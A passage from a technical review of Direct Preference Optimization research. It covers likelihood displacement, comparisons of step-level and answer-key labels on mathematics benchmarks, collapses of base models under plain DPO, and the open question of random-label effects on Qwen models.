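The first number roughly measures how negative a word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" makes the model less negative in general, and "Yes" becomes more likely. The log-ratio of "No" falls by 1.28 and that of "Never" by 3.28. The gap between them widens by 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.60.

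Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the words that gained notably were harmless variants such as "yes". In a larger experiment, they used preference training to try to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

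Their theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. Removing the most similar pairs from the refusal data prevented the damage, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Similar pairs are also a concern when training on mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ in only one line. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links displacement to similar answers, and finds that it affects held-out prompts as well as the training data.

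DPO also tends to push answers down because cutting a rejected answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% widens its gap with the chosen answer as much as making the chosen answer ten times as likely, and takes far less probability from anything else. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with several losses and tested them on GSM8K. They observed that chosen answers kept losing probability under DPO on both models.

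| Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8% | 38.7% |
| IPO | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 31.5% |
| CPO | 33.1% | 46.9% |
| InfoPO | 32.1% | 49.1% |

CPO and InfoPO contain a term that makes the chosen answer more probable, and they beat DPO by 8 to 11 points, a much bigger effect than Li found. The base model also changed how the other losses ranked. IPO beat DPO on Mistral but scored 16 points below it on Llama. Xiao and colleagues give no scores for the untrained models, so DPO may have lowered their accuracy or just failed to raise it. Making the chosen answer more probable can hurt chat performance, since CPO had a lower win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 with both models.

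The problem also appears with pseudo-labels. When the models wrote their own answers and the small reward model PairRM labelled them, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 49.8% on GSM8K after DPO, 67.4% after CPO and 69.8% after InfoPO.

### When DPO ruins a mathematics model

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. It compares plain DPO with two methods that label individual steps of a solution. All four base models had already undergone SFT on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

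| Base model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 70.7% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 62.3% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 88.3% | 27.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

On MATH, DPO cut Qwen2's accuracy from 53.9% to 20.0% and left DeepSeekMath's at 51.7%. The difference can't come from the SFT data, because both models had trained on the same two synthetic datasets. Qwen2's accuracy fell on easy problems too, from 92.7% to 25.6% on AddSub, a set of simple additions and subtractions. This looks more like a failure to write usable answers than slightly worse reasoning.

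Step-DPO (2024) keeps DPO's loss but changes the preference pairs. It uses GPT-4 or people to find the first wrong step in a solution, then pairs that step with a correct one that could follow the same earlier steps. The model therefore doesn't learn to avoid the correct steps before the mistake. Step-DPO raised GSM8K scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points but lowered Llama 3's score on MATH by 0.8 points.

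Full-Step-DPO labels every step by machine:

1. Qwen2 7B writes 32 solutions to each training problem.
2. Every step gets the label 1 if its solution reaches the right final answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A copy of Qwen2 7B learns to predict these labels, and then gives each step a score between 0 and 1.
4. For each problem, the highest-scoring correct solutions and the lowest-scoring incorrect ones form up to 16 preference pairs.

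The labels in step 2 are crude, since a good first step gets a 0 if the model makes a mistake later. But good steps appear more often in solutions that succeed, so the scorer can learn to recognise them. In one example, a man buys speakers and tyres for his car and decides against some CDs. A model added the prices of the speakers and tyres correctly, then also worked out the cost of the CDs. The scorer gave the first step 0.93 and the second 0.36. Xu and colleagues call the scorer self-supervised, but its labels depend on an answer key.

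Xu and colleagues found that finishing the solution several times from each step, as Jiao and colleagues did with programs, took much more compute and changed accuracy by only about a point.

The scores $r_i$ then become weights on the steps' gradients. For a chosen solution, the weight on step $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

For a rejected solution, $\gamma$ changes sign, so the steps that look worst get the most weight. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so one step can count at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as much as another in the same solution. If the two steps from the car example were in a rejected solution, the bad step would get a weight of 0.57 and the good one 0.43.

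That is a small adjustment to have prevented a 61-point fall, so the averaging may matter more. Plain DPO adds up the gradients of all the steps, so a long solution affects the update more than a short one, whereas the weights in Full-Step-DPO always add up to 1. By Xu and colleagues' formula, their method becomes DPO with each solution's gradient divided by its number of steps as $\gamma$ approaches zero, although they say it becomes plain DPO. A run with equal weights on Qwen2 would have separated the effect of the averaging from that of the step labels.

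### Could better tuning have prevented it?

Xu and colleagues don't report tuning plain DPO, and other studies suggest that its settings were part of the problem. Tu and colleagues used plain DPO on Qwen2.5-7B with the same learning rate, and it gained 6 points. They trained on at most one pair for each of MATH's 7,500 training problems, in batches of 256, which is about 30 updates. Full-Step-DPO's data had up to 16 pairs for each of roughly 10,000 problems, in batches of 64, so the DPO baseline had up to 2,500 updates if it used the same pairs. Xu and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.05, half of Tu and colleagues' value, which lets the model move further from its reference.

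With so much more training and a weaker restraint, displacement had far more opportunity to build up. A developer who checked accuracy on a few hundred held-out problems would have noticed and stopped training early. By comparison, Pang and colleagues' single round of plain DPO on Llama 2 70B gave disappointing but not disastrous results.

Tuning doesn't explain why DeepSeekMath avoided collapse, though. The training text may have been more familiar to some of the four base models than to others. Xu and colleagues don't specify which model wrote the solutions in the preference pairs, and pairs written by Qwen2 would probably affect it differently from pairs written by another model. The collapses are good evidence that plain DPO can fail on long solutions, but weak evidence that step labels are needed to prevent this.

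### One round on three base models

Tu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of label sources across base models. Each model wrote eight solutions to every MATH training problem and was then trained with one round of DPO. In one version, the labels came from the answer key. In others, they came from a reward model that scored either whole solutions or individual steps. The last version used the step scores but also paired the best correct solutions with high-scoring ones that the answer key showed to be wrong. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, a subset of MATH and two other problem sets.

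| Labels | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 56.7% | 49.0% | 25.4% |
| Answer key | 63.0% | 53.7% | 25.7% |
| Reward model, whole solutions | 62.2% | 54.1% | 25.4% |
| Reward model, steps | 62.8% | 53.9% | 26.4% |
| Step scores and answer key | 64.0% | 53.9% | 26.5% |

The answer key and the two reward models gave results within a point of each other on every base model. Changing the base model made a difference of about 6 points. (The pseudo-labels had help from gold ones, because Tu and colleagues used reference answers to clean the reward models' training data.)

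Each later round of training added less than the first. Tu and colleagues retrained the step reward model between rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.7% to 62.7% in the first round, then to 64.0% and 65.8%. They then tried six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, with about 8,000 problems and labels from the answer key. The table compares the resulting model with two that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on the same number of problems.

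| Training | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 32.0% |
| Six rounds of DPO | 74.8% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 67.5% | 26.7% | 48.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 77.2% | 33.5% | 37.6% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.8% |
| PURE-VR | 79.8% | 36.8% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 47.7% |

The averages support the claim that DPO matched reinforcement learning, but they weight AMC's 40 problems and AIME's 30 as heavily as the much larger sets. Over the other three benchmarks, DPO averaged 49.0%, close to SimpleRL-Zero's 49.4% but clearly below PURE-VR's 52.8%. DPO used much less compute, taking less than a day on four GPUs, while SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 faster ones. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO explores too little to keep improving in long training runs.

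In Li's experiment at 1.5B, by contrast, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points. Li gave DPO a fixed set of pairs, so the repeated rounds of fresh solutions probably account for much of the difference between the two studies.

### What the base model brings

When a model labels its own solutions, the quality of the labels depends on the model's ability, so training on majority votes could collapse on problems that the model almost never solved. Size matters less for a method that doesn't prompt the model for a judgement. In Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments, prompted judges improved greatly with size, while probes worked on models too small to act as judges.

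To benefit from DPO, a model also needs a gap between its usual answer and the best it can produce. Before DPO, Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.2% of MATH-500 with one solution, 74.6% with a vote among eight, and 87.8% if a problem counted as solved when any of the eight was correct. DPO with the best labels raised the share solved with one solution to 75.8%, but the share solved by at least one of eight rose only to 88.8%. DPO mostly made the model solve on its first attempt problems it could already solve in one of eight. Having little room to improve may also explain why Step-DPO and Full-Step-DPO added so little to Qwen2 and DeepSeekMath, which already solved more than 86% of GSM8K.

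A model that solves many more problems with several attempts than with one doesn't always gain from DPO. Llama 3.1 8B solved 21.6% of MATH-500 with one attempt and 48.2% when any of eight could count, yet training on any of the four kinds of label didn't improve its score. Tu and colleagues think this is because Qwen2.5 already had habits that DPO could strengthen, such as checking its work, and Llama lacked them.

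Llama's earlier training may also explain its result. Llama scored 1.9% with the prompt that brought Qwen2.5-7B to 56.7%, so Tu and colleagues first gave it SFT on GSM8K and MATH solutions. Preference training then reused problems whose solutions Llama had just been trained to imitate, and it lasted only about 30 updates. Other Llama models have gained much more from preference training. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B gained more than 20 points on GSM8K with a loss that protects the chosen answer. A failure on Llama under one recipe is therefore weak evidence of how Llama would do under another.

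Prior training on similar material makes all these gains harder to interpret. The right prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 16.9% to 56.7%, so the model could already do much more mathematics than its default answers showed. Any training that leads it to use the right format and style will look effective, even if the labels contribute little.

### Random labels on Qwen models

In 2025, researchers reported that reinforcement learning improved some Qwen models' mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. If DPO behaved the same way, a good result with pseudo-labels on Qwen would be poor evidence that the pseudo-labels were accurate. None of the mathematics experiments described here tested this by running DPO on random or reversed labels.

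Theory gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step makes an answer more probable if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts. If labels are set by coin toss, every answer wins half its comparisons on average, which is what the model predicts before training, so the first steps have no consistent direction. Later steps could still change the model by fitting noise in a particular set of labels.

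In Galatolo and Beloucif's chat experiments, DPO on random labels seemed to account for much of the improvement over SFT, on Llama and Gemma models as well as Qwen. In Geng and colleagues' control, however, reversed labels slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average. Until someone tests random and reversed labels on mathematics, results from Llama or another model family are a useful check on any gain shown only on Qwen.
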